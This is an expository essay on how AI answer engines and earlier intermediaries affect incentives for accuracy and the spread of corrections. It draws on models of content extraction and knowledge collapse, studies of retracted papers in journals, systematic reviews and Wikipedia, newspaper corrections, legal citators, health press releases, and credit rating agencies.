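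Suppose a publisher of the highest quality, 1, earns 10 from search visits when the engine keeps none of their value. If it leaves by blocking the engine's crawler, it can earn 6 from other sources, minus a blocking cost of 2, for a net of 4. Both revenues are proportional to quality, but the cost of blocking is the same for every publisher. Nobody leaves until the engine keeps more than 60% of the value. At 80%, the best publisher earns 2 by staying and 4 by leaving, while one of quality 0.4 earns 0.8 by staying and 0.4 by leaving. Every publisher above 0.5 leaves, so the engine has to answer from the lower-quality publishers that remain.

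Publishers who stay have less money for new pages, and Peyronnet assumes they also shift toward material that goes out of date quickly. Beyond a certain level of extraction, new material no longer replaces what becomes outdated, and the open collection shrinks toward zero. An engine that maximizes the quality of today's answers can cross this threshold, but one optimized for the long run stays below it. Competition between engines worsens the problem because each bears only part of the damage it does. Peyronnet also cites a model with the opposite result, in which AI takes over easy tasks and training on people's contributions can raise overall quality.

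Producers may also change what they write about. In Liu and Zhu's (2026) model, from *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, each producer divides a limited capacity between information that everyone values, such as a product's safety, and information that suits a particular audience, such as how the product fits a sustainable lifestyle. A weak AI system changes nothing. A somewhat better one forces producers to cut prices even though no reader switches to it. Once the AI is good enough, the readers who were a poor match for any one producer switch to it, and producers cater more narrowly to their remaining readers.

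In the middle stage, the income that a producer has at stake could fall before its audience does, so stable readership wouldn't show that its incentive to protect its reputation was intact. In an extension of the model, the AI learns from what producers publish, and they hold back broadly useful information partly to weaken the AI as a competitor. The shift toward narrow content is smaller when more producers compete.

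*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the people who use AI. A good decision in the model requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. People who work to understand their own case also add a little to general knowledge, like a programmer who fixes a bug and posts the solution, but they aren't rewarded for that contribution. General knowledge goes out of date and needs constant renewal. AI gives advice about the particular case and, in the basic version of the model, adds nothing to general knowledge.

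Better advice leads people to make less effort, which shrinks the stock of general knowledge and makes effort even less worthwhile. This spiral can end in the loss of all general knowledge only if the elasticity of effort, meaning the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%, is above 4. When little knowledge remains, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of the stock, so a quarter of the stock needs only a sixteenth of the effort. A fall to a quarter of the stock also halves the reward for effort. With an elasticity of 2, people would then cut their effort to a quarter, which is more than enough to maintain the stock, so knowledge would recover. With an elasticity of 6, they would cut it to a sixty-fourth, and knowledge would keep declining.

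Below the critical value, more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge but can't start a self-reinforcing collapse. Above it, knowledge may settle at a high level or fall to zero, depending on its starting level, and once AI is accurate enough, knowledge always falls to zero. In both cases, under a technical condition, welfare is highest at some limited level of accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues derive an ideal policy for the case above the critical value, in which a regulator caps the accuracy of AI advice. If knowledge had fallen too low, the regulator would first withhold the advice until knowledge recovered.

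That policy would require great precision. The model's formulas imply that, when people pool general knowledge extremely well, the best accuracy in the dangerous case is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A regulator that overestimated that level by a quarter could cause the collapse it wanted to prevent. Better pooling of human knowledge is a safer remedy because it always raises welfare in the model.

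*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the model's result depends, and that AI may be able to produce general knowledge itself. It already does so in mathematics, where computers can check its proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues include an extension for such cases, in which the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every generation in the model is made up of identical people who never overlap with the next, and argues that including older people who pass on knowledge would change the results about stability.

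The model's most important assumption for accountability is that nobody is rewarded for adding to general knowledge. Science has long rewarded people for this by naming them as the source of their discoveries and giving them jobs and grants. The model therefore exaggerates the danger in fields where credit works well. It would describe those fields better if AI answers left out the names behind findings and researchers stopped getting credit.

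*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, 2026) presents a related model of AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and then influence those beliefs. If a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across a broad range of settings. Systems that specialize in one community or topic do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. This gives some formal support to Williams's worry about readers who replace several competing sources with one chatbot.

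### Experts who don't live from readers

The reputation condition fits newsrooms, independent reviewers and consultants best, because their income depends on an audience that can leave. Many experts earn their income in other ways.

A university pays its scientists whether or not the public reads their papers. Their premium is promotions, grants and the respect of colleagues, and the people who award these can read the original work. A chatbot answer that doesn't name the scientists therefore does little to weaken their incentive to be careful. Wansink's critics, the journals and Cornell would have known whose papers to examine even if most people had learned of the findings from a chatbot. The incentive weakens if hiring committees and peer reviewers start relying on AI summaries too. It is also weak near the end of a career. In the table's first case, a producer with only two periods left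 would face an expected loss of about 7 instead of 36.

Licensing affects how much a source can save by being careless. Shapiro's draft shows that a minimum quality standard reduces what a seller can save by doing poor work, so a smaller premium is enough to keep the seller careful. If a license ruled out the worst shortcuts and cut the saving in the example from 20 to 8, being careful would be the better choice even with an expected loss of 8.1. Acemoglu and colleagues also note that required years of medical training make effort less elastic, which moves medicine away from the conditions for collapse. But a medical license mainly governs how doctors treat patients, and may do less to make them careful when they write an article.

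Some experts would be careful even if carelessness carried no penalty. Klein and Leffler assumed there were no such people, whereas Tirole included them, and in his model only the opportunists respond to reputation. Strong concern for reputation can even make advice worse. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026) modelled an expert who recommends a risky option only when the private evidence for it is strong enough. Under a mild condition, experts with better reputations demand stronger evidence, and greater concern for their careers makes them demand even more. A famous doctor might therefore hesitate to recommend a promising treatment that could fail publicly.

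Peyronnet's model depends on a link between visits and income that publicly funded sources don't have. A public health agency can keep publishing guidelines even if every reader gets them through a chatbot. Wikipedia runs on donations and, as *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) points out, doesn't sell advertising or subscriptions, while many publishers need search visits to sell both. But governments and donors still need to know that people use the work they fund, which is harder to show when an answer omits the source's name.

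## How corrections travelled through journals, reviews, encyclopedias and newspapers

In the reputation models, an error is dealt with once someone traces it to its producer. By then others have often repeated it, and each has to learn of the correction and change what they wrote. Correction propagation is the spread of a correction or retraction to later work that repeated the original claim.

Human intermediaries never came close to telling every reader about every correction, though some did much better than others. It is fairer to compare chatbots with that record than with perfect coverage.

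### How long a notice takes

A correction can't spread until someone publishes it. Retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, according to *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese news story about the National Academies' report. Journals rarely disclose when they first heard of a problem, so nobody knows how much of that time passes after they hear. Some papers stay in use far longer, such as a 1975 biomedical paper that a publisher retracted in 2020 (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022, *Continued use of retracted papers*).

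Authors rarely initiate retractions. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,330 retracted clinical trials for *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* and found that journals alone had initiated 85% of the retractions and authors alone 9%. Randy Schekman, who chaired the National Academies committee, says that authors face a huge psychological barrier to correcting honest mistakes.

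His committee wants journals to look for errors themselves, for example by monitoring websites where people criticize published papers. C. K. Gunsalus, a research ethics specialist at the University of Illinois, called this advice sensible. But according to Wen, she also told reporters that parts of the report restate norms that are hard to enforce, such as researchers' continuing responsibility for their published work.

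### Citations after retraction

Hsiao and Schneider took 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and searched the full text of open-access articles for sentences that cited them. They counted a citation as late only if it came after the calendar year of the retraction, which gave authors time to learn of it. They looked for words such as "retracted" in the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side, checked whether the article also cited the retraction notice, and reviewed the matches by hand.

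One study found 9,405 cases in which a later article cited a retracted paper, and only 422 of them (4.5%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors cited the retracted papers mostly in introductions and discussions, as they had before the retraction. The study's keyword search will have missed some acknowledgements, but even if it missed half, the true share would be only 9%.

Retraction may still reduce how often people cite a paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study that compared citations to 250 papers over equal periods before and after retraction. Citations fell for 240 of them. Papers also lose citations as they age, so the drop can't all be attributed to retraction.

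Acknowledgement is much more common for notorious papers. The table gives Hsiao and Schneider's result and those of some earlier studies they reviewed.

| Retracted work | Later citations checked | Share acknowledging the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 54 papers on a radiology method | 559 | 1.1% |
| Papers indexed in PubMed | 9,405 | 4.5% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16% |
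| 20 papers by Scott Reuben, who fabricated data on pain treatment | 267 | 26% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 48% |
| Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism, cited 2011–2018 | 502 | 72% |

The Wakefield figure was only 38% between 2005 and 2010, when the *Lancet* had retracted only part of the paper. Many authors who cite a famous fraud do so to discuss the fraud, so these high rates don't show that researchers check famous papers more carefully. A reader who relied on articles citing an ordinary retracted paper would almost never learn of the problem.

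### Retracted trials in medical reviews

Systematic reviews use a set method to gather the studies on one question. Many include a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results into a single estimate. Committees that write clinical guidelines rely on these reviews, so an unreliable trial can affect treatment even if no practicing doctor has read it.

In the VITALITY project, Xu and colleagues followed the citations of the 1,330 retracted trials. They found that 312 of the trials had entered meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews. The team recalculated 3,902 of these meta-analyses, first with the original data to check that they could reproduce the published result, and then without the retracted trials.

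The direction of the effect reversed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, so a treatment that had looked better than the alternative now looked worse, or vice versa. Statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. In about 79%, neither the direction nor the significance changed. Results were most likely to change in meta-analyses with few trials. Journals had retracted every trial in 5% of the meta-analyses the team found.

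One of the affected reviews, from 2006, compared two drugs for nausea after surgery, droperidol and granisetron. Across all 19 trials, patients given droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea than those given granisetron. After Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, the remaining three showed no clear difference. Journals have also retracted all eight trials that the review used to assess whether droperidol causes dizziness. A 2014 guideline that cited the review called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established".

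The team judged that retracted trials had seriously distorted 68 of the reviews, and found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from those 68. These guidelines did not necessarily give bad advice, because a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result. The 2014 guideline, for example, made no use of the nausea comparison.

The 16% figure also needs care because removing any trial, even a sound one, leaves less data, which can make a significant result nonsignificant. Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison, but they report similar rates for trials that journals retracted for reasons other than data problems. However, those percentages and their margins of error match, to the decimal, those the article gives elsewhere for outcomes that measured a treatment's benefits. One set may be a copying error.

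A smaller study by Possamai and colleagues (2025), which GPnotebook summarizes, found that statistical significance changed in 18 of 173 meta-analyses (about 10%). Both studies looked only at reviews that contained retracted work, so neither measures how common such reviews are.

In the VITALITY sample, 38% of the reviews came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of their trials, which their authors could have found out by checking. The other 62% came out before any of their trials were retracted, so they could only be corrected by a later revision. Most of the reviews in the sample never received a correction. Cochrane, which regularly updates its reviews, dropped some retracted trials from new versions, but journals then retracted other trials that were still in them.

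An earlier study by Avenell and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?*, examined 68 reviews, guidelines and trials that cited a group of trials affected by misconduct. The team judged that the findings of 13 would probably change without the affected trials. By 2018, only one of the 68 appeared to have been reassessed by its authors.

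All these counts leave out unreliable trials that no journal has retracted. *Beyond retractions*, a BMJ Group commentary on VITALITY, describes retractions as a small part of a much larger problem.

### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Volunteers can change a Wikipedia article at any time, which makes Wikipedia a good test of whether easier revision helps. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition and used each article's full edit history to date every change.

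Editors added 608 of these citations before the retraction. They added another 237 afterwards without mentioning the retraction, perhaps because they copied the reference from another article or used a PDF saved earlier. These 845 citations, 72% of the total, needed repair. In the remaining 336, the editor mentioned the retraction from the start.

When Wikipedia editors cited a paper that a journal had already retracted, they noted the retraction 59% of the time (336 of 573), compared with 4.5% in the biomedical articles. Part of the gap probably exists because Wikipedia often cites retracted papers in articles about the scandals they caused.

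Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only if an editor removed it or put a warning in the main text. A warning in the reference list didn't count, because most readers never look there. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations and added a warning to 103. The other 278, about a third of the total, had neither.

Wikipedia editors took a median of 3.7 years to repair a citation of a retracted paper, counted from the retraction or from the date the citation was added, whichever came later. Repair was fastest in the physical sciences, at about 7 months. It took 5 years in the health sciences, even though Wikipedia has an organized group of editors for medicine, and 7 years in the life sciences. Articles that cited retracted papers without marking them as retracted had drawn more than 250 million views, though many of those readers won't have seen the passage containing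 the citation.

The strongest predictor that editors would repair a citation of a retracted paper was a warning from RetractionBot, a program that flags such citations in an article's reference list. Among citations not yet repaired, editors fixed the flagged ones at 2.3 times the rate of similar unflagged ones. Editors were also quicker to repair citations if the paper was free to read, if people had discussed it widely on Twitter, or if the article had from the start described the paper as disputed. They were slower to repair citations of papers that other scientists had cited heavily.

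Whether an article had a handful of editors or hundreds made no measurable difference to how quickly a retracted source was removed, once other factors were taken into account.

This is an observational study, so the bot may not have caused all of the improvement. RetractionBot can flag only references it can match to a database, which may also be easier for people to find. But Shi and colleagues compared the period before each flag with the period after it, which rules out the simplest error, that old unrepaired citations had more time to be flagged.

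### Newspaper corrections

Newspapers have printed corrections for generations, but they correct only a small part of what they get wrong. For *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), the journalism researcher Scott Maier asked sources for stories in ten American daily newspapers to check those stories. The sources identified factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of these, or just under 2%.

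The sources decided what counted as an error. Some of their complaints will have been trivial or wrong, but the gap is too large for those to explain all of it. A newspaper usually corrects an error because somebody reports it, and a person who finds their job title wrong in a story may not bother.

A printed correction appears on a later day than the story and usually on a different page, so many people who read the story never see it. Online, a newsroom can attach the correction to the story, which helps people who open the page afterwards but not those who had already read it or who find the claim in another outlet's copy.

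### Legal citators

American courts generally follow earlier decisions, so a lawyer who relies on a case needs to know whether a later court has overruled it. Services called citators provide this information, and they are a rare example of an industry that exists largely to pass on corrections. In the 1870s, according to LexisNexis, a publishing salesman named Frank Shepard began selling lists of the later authorities that cited each case. LexisNexis sells the modern version, Shepard's, whose main rivals are Westlaw's KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite.

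Editors at a citator read new decisions and label how each one treats the cases it cites. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) lists the labels, which range from "distinguished", meaning the court found that the earlier case didn't fit the new facts, to "overruled". A lawyer who opens the earlier case then sees a colored flag beside it.

Lawyers also have a strong reason to check whether a case is still good law. Kristina Niedringhaus notes in a 2019 review for Jotwell that a lawyer who fails to use a citator risks a scolding from the judge, professional discipline or a malpractice claim. A scientist who cites a retracted paper faces no comparable penalty.

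Even so, citators often disagree. The 2018 study that Niedringhaus was reviewing, by the law librarian Paul Hellyer, examined 357 citations that at least one of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite had labelled as negative. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53, so they disagreed in 85%. After reading the decisions himself, Hellyer concluded that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds.

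These figures don't mean that citators miss most overruled cases. Hellyer's sample leaves out every citation that all three services treated as harmless, and most negative labels are mild. Demir and Canbaz reused 239 of his citations, of which 132 could acceptably be labelled "distinguished" and only 30 belonged to the group for overruled, reversed or otherwise invalidated cases.

But the services made serious mistakes too. The US Supreme Court had overruled four of the cases in Hellyer's sample. Each service mislabelled at least one of them, and one mislabelled three. Such mistakes can lead to wrong labels on other citations.

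Working out what a later decision meant was a bigger problem than finding it. A court can reject part of an earlier ruling, or undermine it without using the word "overrule". Hellyer accepted more than one label for about a fifth of the citations that Demir and Canbaz reused. In *Yellow Flag Fever*, Kirschenfeld (2016) found that a structured list of permitted labels made a citator only marginally more accurate.

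Automation had not solved the problem by 2025 either. Demir and Canbaz gave the relevant paragraphs to several models from that year. The best one chose an acceptable label from five broad groups 79% of the time and recognized 21 of the 30 invalidated cases. Newer models may do better.

More flags don't necessarily help. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) compares the two services on 1,000 cases and reports that KeyCite left more than three-quarters unflagged, while Shepard's marked nearly all of them. LexisNexis presents this as an advantage of its own product, but the comparison counts flags and doesn't show how many were right.

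### Databases and standards for retractions

Science has parts of a citator, but no editors who read every new paper for it. Most journals give each paper a permanent identifier, called a DOI, and register it with an organization called Crossref. When a journal retracts a paper, it can send Crossref an update linked to the same DOI. Retraction Watch, a news site, built a database of retractions with their dates and reasons. Crossref acquired the database in 2023 and hosts a copy, which Retraction Watch now links to.

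A retraction is in some ways easier to pass on than an overruled case, because it concerns one identified document and software can look it up without interpreting anything. A reference manager or a journal's submission system can check a whole bibliography against a retraction database in seconds.

The system fails when publishers don't send the update or an index doesn't pick it up. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023), by Jodi Schneider and colleagues, compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Of about 50,000 papers that at least one of the four listed as retracted, almost 30% also appeared in another without being marked as retracted. A researcher who checks only one index can therefore be wrong about whether a paper has been retracted.

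Schneider had already led a project on this problem. The resulting *Recommendations from the Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* (Schneider, Woods and colleagues, 2021) called for consistent and timely public information about retractions, and NISO's 2024 recommendation grew out of that work. NISO asks publishers to put "RETRACTED" at the start of the paper's title, give the retraction notice its own DOI, and send the new status to the indexes, which are then supposed to display it.

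Better compliance would still leave three gaps. Older papers often have no DOI, so automatic matching misses them. Old PDFs stay unlabelled. A database entry gives only the retracted paper's status and doesn't identify which later papers depended on its finding, or which of those would reach a different conclusion without it. Xu and colleagues needed 60 trained student volunteers to extract the data for tracing these effects, and they covered only clinical trials.

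### What made corrections travel

Telling people about a retraction was not enough to get publications corrected. In a randomized trial published in 2022, Avenell and colleagues emailed authors whose reviews and guidelines cited retracted trials, and in some cases the journal editors too. Although these people could have made corrections, 89% of the publications remained uncorrected a year later. Wikipedia's editors responded much better to RetractionBot. This is most likely because fixing a Wikipedia citation takes a few minutes and needs nobody's permission, whereas review authors have to redo the analysis and persuade a journal to publish the result.

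Corrections also depended on later work citing the original source. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of one retracted paper, in which researchers identified 161 articles that cited papers describing its methods or results. Of these, 23 used information from the retracted paper without citing it, so checking their references against a database would not have found the problem.

Naming the people responsible did little to get errors corrected. Scientific articles have named authors, yet over 95% of authors who cited retracted papers didn't mention the retraction. No individual Wikipedia contributor is accountable for any particular claim, as Shi and colleagues point out, yet editors eventually repaired two-thirds of the citations that needed it. An author's name helps readers find who made the original error, but it gives people who repeat the error little reason to check. Lawyers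 can lose a case or face discipline for repeating an error, so they pay for citators.

Public attention helped with the Wakefield paper and with papers discussed on Twitter, but it can't help with thousands of obscure retractions.

The developer of an intermediary model can check retrieved papers against the Retraction Watch database before the model answers, and a single change to the software would reach every later user. Outsiders can't make that change themselves, the way they can correct a Wikipedia article, and no public edit history shows whether anyone has made it. When a model repeats a claim from its weights, there is no reference for anyone to check, as with the 23 articles that used the retracted finding without citing it.

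## What kept earlier intermediaries honest, and what did not

Many intermediaries are under less pressure than lawyers to check their sources. Researchers have closely measured two such cases, health news and credit ratings. They show how far reputation or the threat of a lawsuit can keep an intermediary accurate when readers can't check the original work.

### Where exaggerated health news starts

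People often blame journalists for exaggerated health stories. Many of these stories begin with a press release, an announcement that a university or journal sends to newsrooms. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) investigated who added the exaggeration. The study covered 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories that followed.

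The team counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. For example, a study might find that people under more stress drink more wine, and the news story might say that wine causes stress. The team then checked whether the press release had already made the same exaggeration.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories if the release exaggerated | Share of news stories if it did not | Odds ratio |
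|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behavior | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Claim about people from research on animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For causal claims, 81% means odds of about 4.3 and 18% means odds of about 0.22, so the odds were roughly 20 times higher after an exaggerated release.

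Multiplying these rates by the number of stories in each group suggests that 70% to 86% of the exaggerated stories, depending on the kind of exaggeration, followed a release that contained the same kind. Journalists also exaggerated some stories when the release contained no such exaggeration.

Universities normally issue a press release only after the scientists approve it, so Sumner and colleagues assigned most of the responsibility to the scientists. But a reader who notices the exaggeration will probably blame the newspaper, because its name is on the story, and the scientist can point to a more cautious journal article. In terms of the reputation condition, the reader has detected the error but traced it to the wrong person, so the scientist loses little.

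Exaggeration didn't clearly lead to more coverage either. Newsrooms covered 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a journalist might each exaggerate a striking result independently. The study also used the journal article as its baseline, and articles can be misleading too. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, looked for "spin", meaning reporting that emphasizes a treatment's benefits. Among 41 news stories about clinical trials, only four contained spin when the article's abstract did not.

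### Repeating the study and changing the releases

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with 348 releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. The result for causal claims hardly changed, with 82% of news stories exaggerating when the release did and 16% when it did not. They also found the link for animal research again.

For advice, the link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news stories disappeared. News stories contained exaggerated advice 49% of the time after an exaggerated release and 60% of the time after a careful one. The definition of exaggerated advice may explain this result. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer added a warning not to eat too much, the coders had to count the warning as exaggerated advice.

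The share of press releases that exaggerated what animal research showed about people fell from 36% to 21%. Over the same period, many British universities had signed an agreement to mention animal research in their press releases. Bratton and colleagues think this probably explains the drop, since some press officers had avoided mentioning animals so as not to identify the laboratories. They also describe a Dutch study that found the same link between releases and news. But in that study, exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so exaggeration may sometimes help a release reach the news.

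*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial of 312 draft press releases from nine British press offices. The team randomly assigned each draft to receive one of four suggestions: wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a correlation; a sentence on whether the study could show causation; both of these changes; or only an irrelevant change of synonym. The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

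Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when researchers had set out to correct the press release's claims and in 52% when they had not. The stories' main claims showed no clear improvement. The trial had little chance of finding a larger effect, because many press offices were already writing carefully. Main claims matched the evidence in 82% of final releases even in the groups not assigned to corrected claims, compared with 91% in the groups that were.

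When Adams and colleagues compared releases by their final wording instead of by randomly assigned group, the differences were much larger. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after a release with a matching headline and 32% after one without. A statement about causation appeared in 20% of stories if the release had included one and in under 1% if it hadn't. Because these comparisons weren't randomized, other differences between the releases could partly explain the results. The trial therefore gives only modest evidence that better releases improve the news, but it gives press officers little reason to fear that caution will reduce coverage, since 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the team had tried to correct their claims.

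Publicity may have helped as well. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) compared releases from the six months after the 2014 study with those from the same months a year earlier. The share that overstated causation fell from 28% to 13%, but it had been 19% in 2011, so early 2014 may have been unusually bad. They also found that about 40% of the journal articles based on correlations already made causal claims, so a newspaper or chatbot that summarized those articles accurately would repeat the mistake.

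Ben Goldacre, a doctor who writes about bad science, proposed in a letter to the *BMJ* (Goldacre, 2014) that every press release from an academic journal should name people who take full responsibility for it, including at least one author of the paper. In a later editorial, quoted in the New Zealand Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media's exaggerated reporting of health findings*, he added that journals should publish criticism of a release just as they publish criticism of the paper. This would direct blame to the people who approved the wording, but the studies don't test whether it would make them more careful.

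### Why borrowers pay for credit ratings

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, to D, for a borrower that has already defaulted. Ratings of BBB− and above are called "investment grade", and those below are "speculative". Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt, so a single step on the scale can determine who can buy a bond.

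Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the credit rating business. They once charged investors for ratings, but in the early 1970s they switched to charging the issuer, the company or government that borrows the money. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let investors share ratings without paying. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond issues, or up to $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

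An issuer wants a high rating because it lowers the cost of borrowing, and the issuer can give future business to a more generous agency. The agencies argued that inflated ratings would ruin them, because investors would stop believing the ratings and issuers would have no reason to buy them. In June 2007, a bank analyst reported S&P's position that "reputation is more important than revenues".

By then the agencies had given high ratings to many securities built from home loans. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the borrowers' payments, with some investors first in line to be paid and others bearing the first losses. Agencies rated many of the safer claims as highly as the debt of the strongest companies. Large numbers of these highly rated securities defaulted in 2007 and 2008, and many economists think the inflated ratings helped cause the financial crisis.

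Reputation had worked better for ordinary company bonds than for mortgage securities. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all American corporate bonds sold to the public, even if the issuer refuses to pay, and can do so from published accounts. An issuer of mortgage securities could prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding information about the loans. It could then approach several agencies and publish only the ratings it liked, which is known as ratings shopping. A temporary boom weakens the effect of reputation further, since an agency can earn a lot from generous ratings now and has less business to lose later. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007.

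Inflated credit ratings are still a problem. A column in the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin, *信用评级行业的结构性重塑* (2026), reports that 65.7% of China's outstanding corporate and similar bonds had an AAA rating in early 2026, compared with under 1% of American corporate bonds. Chinese regulators began a campaign against inflated AAA ratings that March. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports that ratings of private loans, a $1.8 trillion market, also understate risk.

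### More competition, worse ratings

Politicians and regulators often argued that more competition would make credit ratings more accurate. Fitch's growth offered a way to test this, because it was much faster in some industries than in others. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn compared how Moody's and S&P rated companies as Fitch's share changed, allowing for fixed differences between industries and for trends that affected all of them.

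As Fitch gained ground, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and predicted defaults less well. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely as those it rated investment grade to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

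They think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which means a lower premium in the reputation condition. Feedback is also slow, because an agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before the borrower has to repay it.

Fitch might instead have grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked this by predicting defaults from companies' accounts, and their predictions were just as accurate where Fitch's share was high. Other hidden differences between industries could still matter, so Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015).

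Evidence from other markets is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller rival, did. Becker and Milbourn also cite research in which competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Those analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice, and their short-term predictions soon prove right or wrong.

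### What the agencies did when they became liable

For decades, American rating agencies defended themselves in court by arguing that ratings were opinions, which the Constitution protects as free speech. A separate rule exempted them from the liability that accountants and other experts face for false statements in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public. Congress abolished that exemption in July 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis. A company could then include a rating in its registration statement only if the agency agreed to be named as an expert, which allowed investors to sue the agency if the rating was misleading.

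The rating agencies S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS refused consent and withdrew their ratings from public offering documents, and Ford's lending company had to halt a sale of securities backed by car loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, required issuers of such securities to disclose any rating that the sale depended on, and Ford couldn't do that without the agencies' consent.

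The SEC's staff gave way within a day of the law's signing, promising not to recommend action against issuers of asset-backed securities who left the ratings out. The promise was at first for six months. That November, the staff's letter *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) extended it "pending further notice" because the rating agencies still refused consent. Asset Securitization Report's *SEC extends no action letter on 436(g) repeal* describes the industry's warning that without an extension the whole public market for these securities would have closed in January. Sales continued, investors could still find the ratings elsewhere, and the agencies avoided liability as experts.

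The Commonwealth of Massachusetts objected that the SEC was undermining Congress's intent. The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2022) and other signatories were still asking the SEC to withdraw the relief more than a decade later. Withdrawing it would have done little for mortgage securities in 2025. Mondaq's *SEC solicits input on RMBS disclosure and registration requirements* reports that issuers had sold all new securities backed by home loans privately since 2014, without registering them.

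### Whether liability improved ratings

Other parts of Dodd-Frank did take effect. Investors who sued a rating agency for fraud no longer had to show that it knew a rating was false or didn't care whether it was. They could instead show that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The law also made it easier for the SEC to penalize agencies.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares corporate bond ratings from 2006 until the law passed with those from the following two years. In the later period, the odds that a bond had a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high, holding other factors constant. The odds of a "false warning", defined as a speculative rating on a bond that didn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which lowered a bond's price by 0.65% on average,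 compared with 1.02% before the law. Their reactions to upgrades didn't change significantly.

They attribute this to a one-sided penalty. An agency that gives a good rating to a company that later defaults may face a lawsuit, but hardly anyone sues over a bad rating for a company that survives. The agency can therefore protect itself by rating everyone lower. Investors know this and discount its downgrades, including those based on real information. The odds of a false warning rose more than eightfold in industries where Fitch was weakest and where Moody's and S&P presumably had the most reputation to protect.

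This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that liability made ratings worse. Most speculative bonds do not default in any given year, so almost any move toward stricter ratings produces more false warnings. Agencies also changed ratings in smaller steps after the law passed, which could explain part of the weaker reaction to downgrades. The recovery from a severe recession could also have affected the results, although they held up when Dimitrov and colleagues adjusted for economic conditions. The results cover only corporate bonds, where ratings had been more reliable, and may not apply to the mortgage products that prompted the law.

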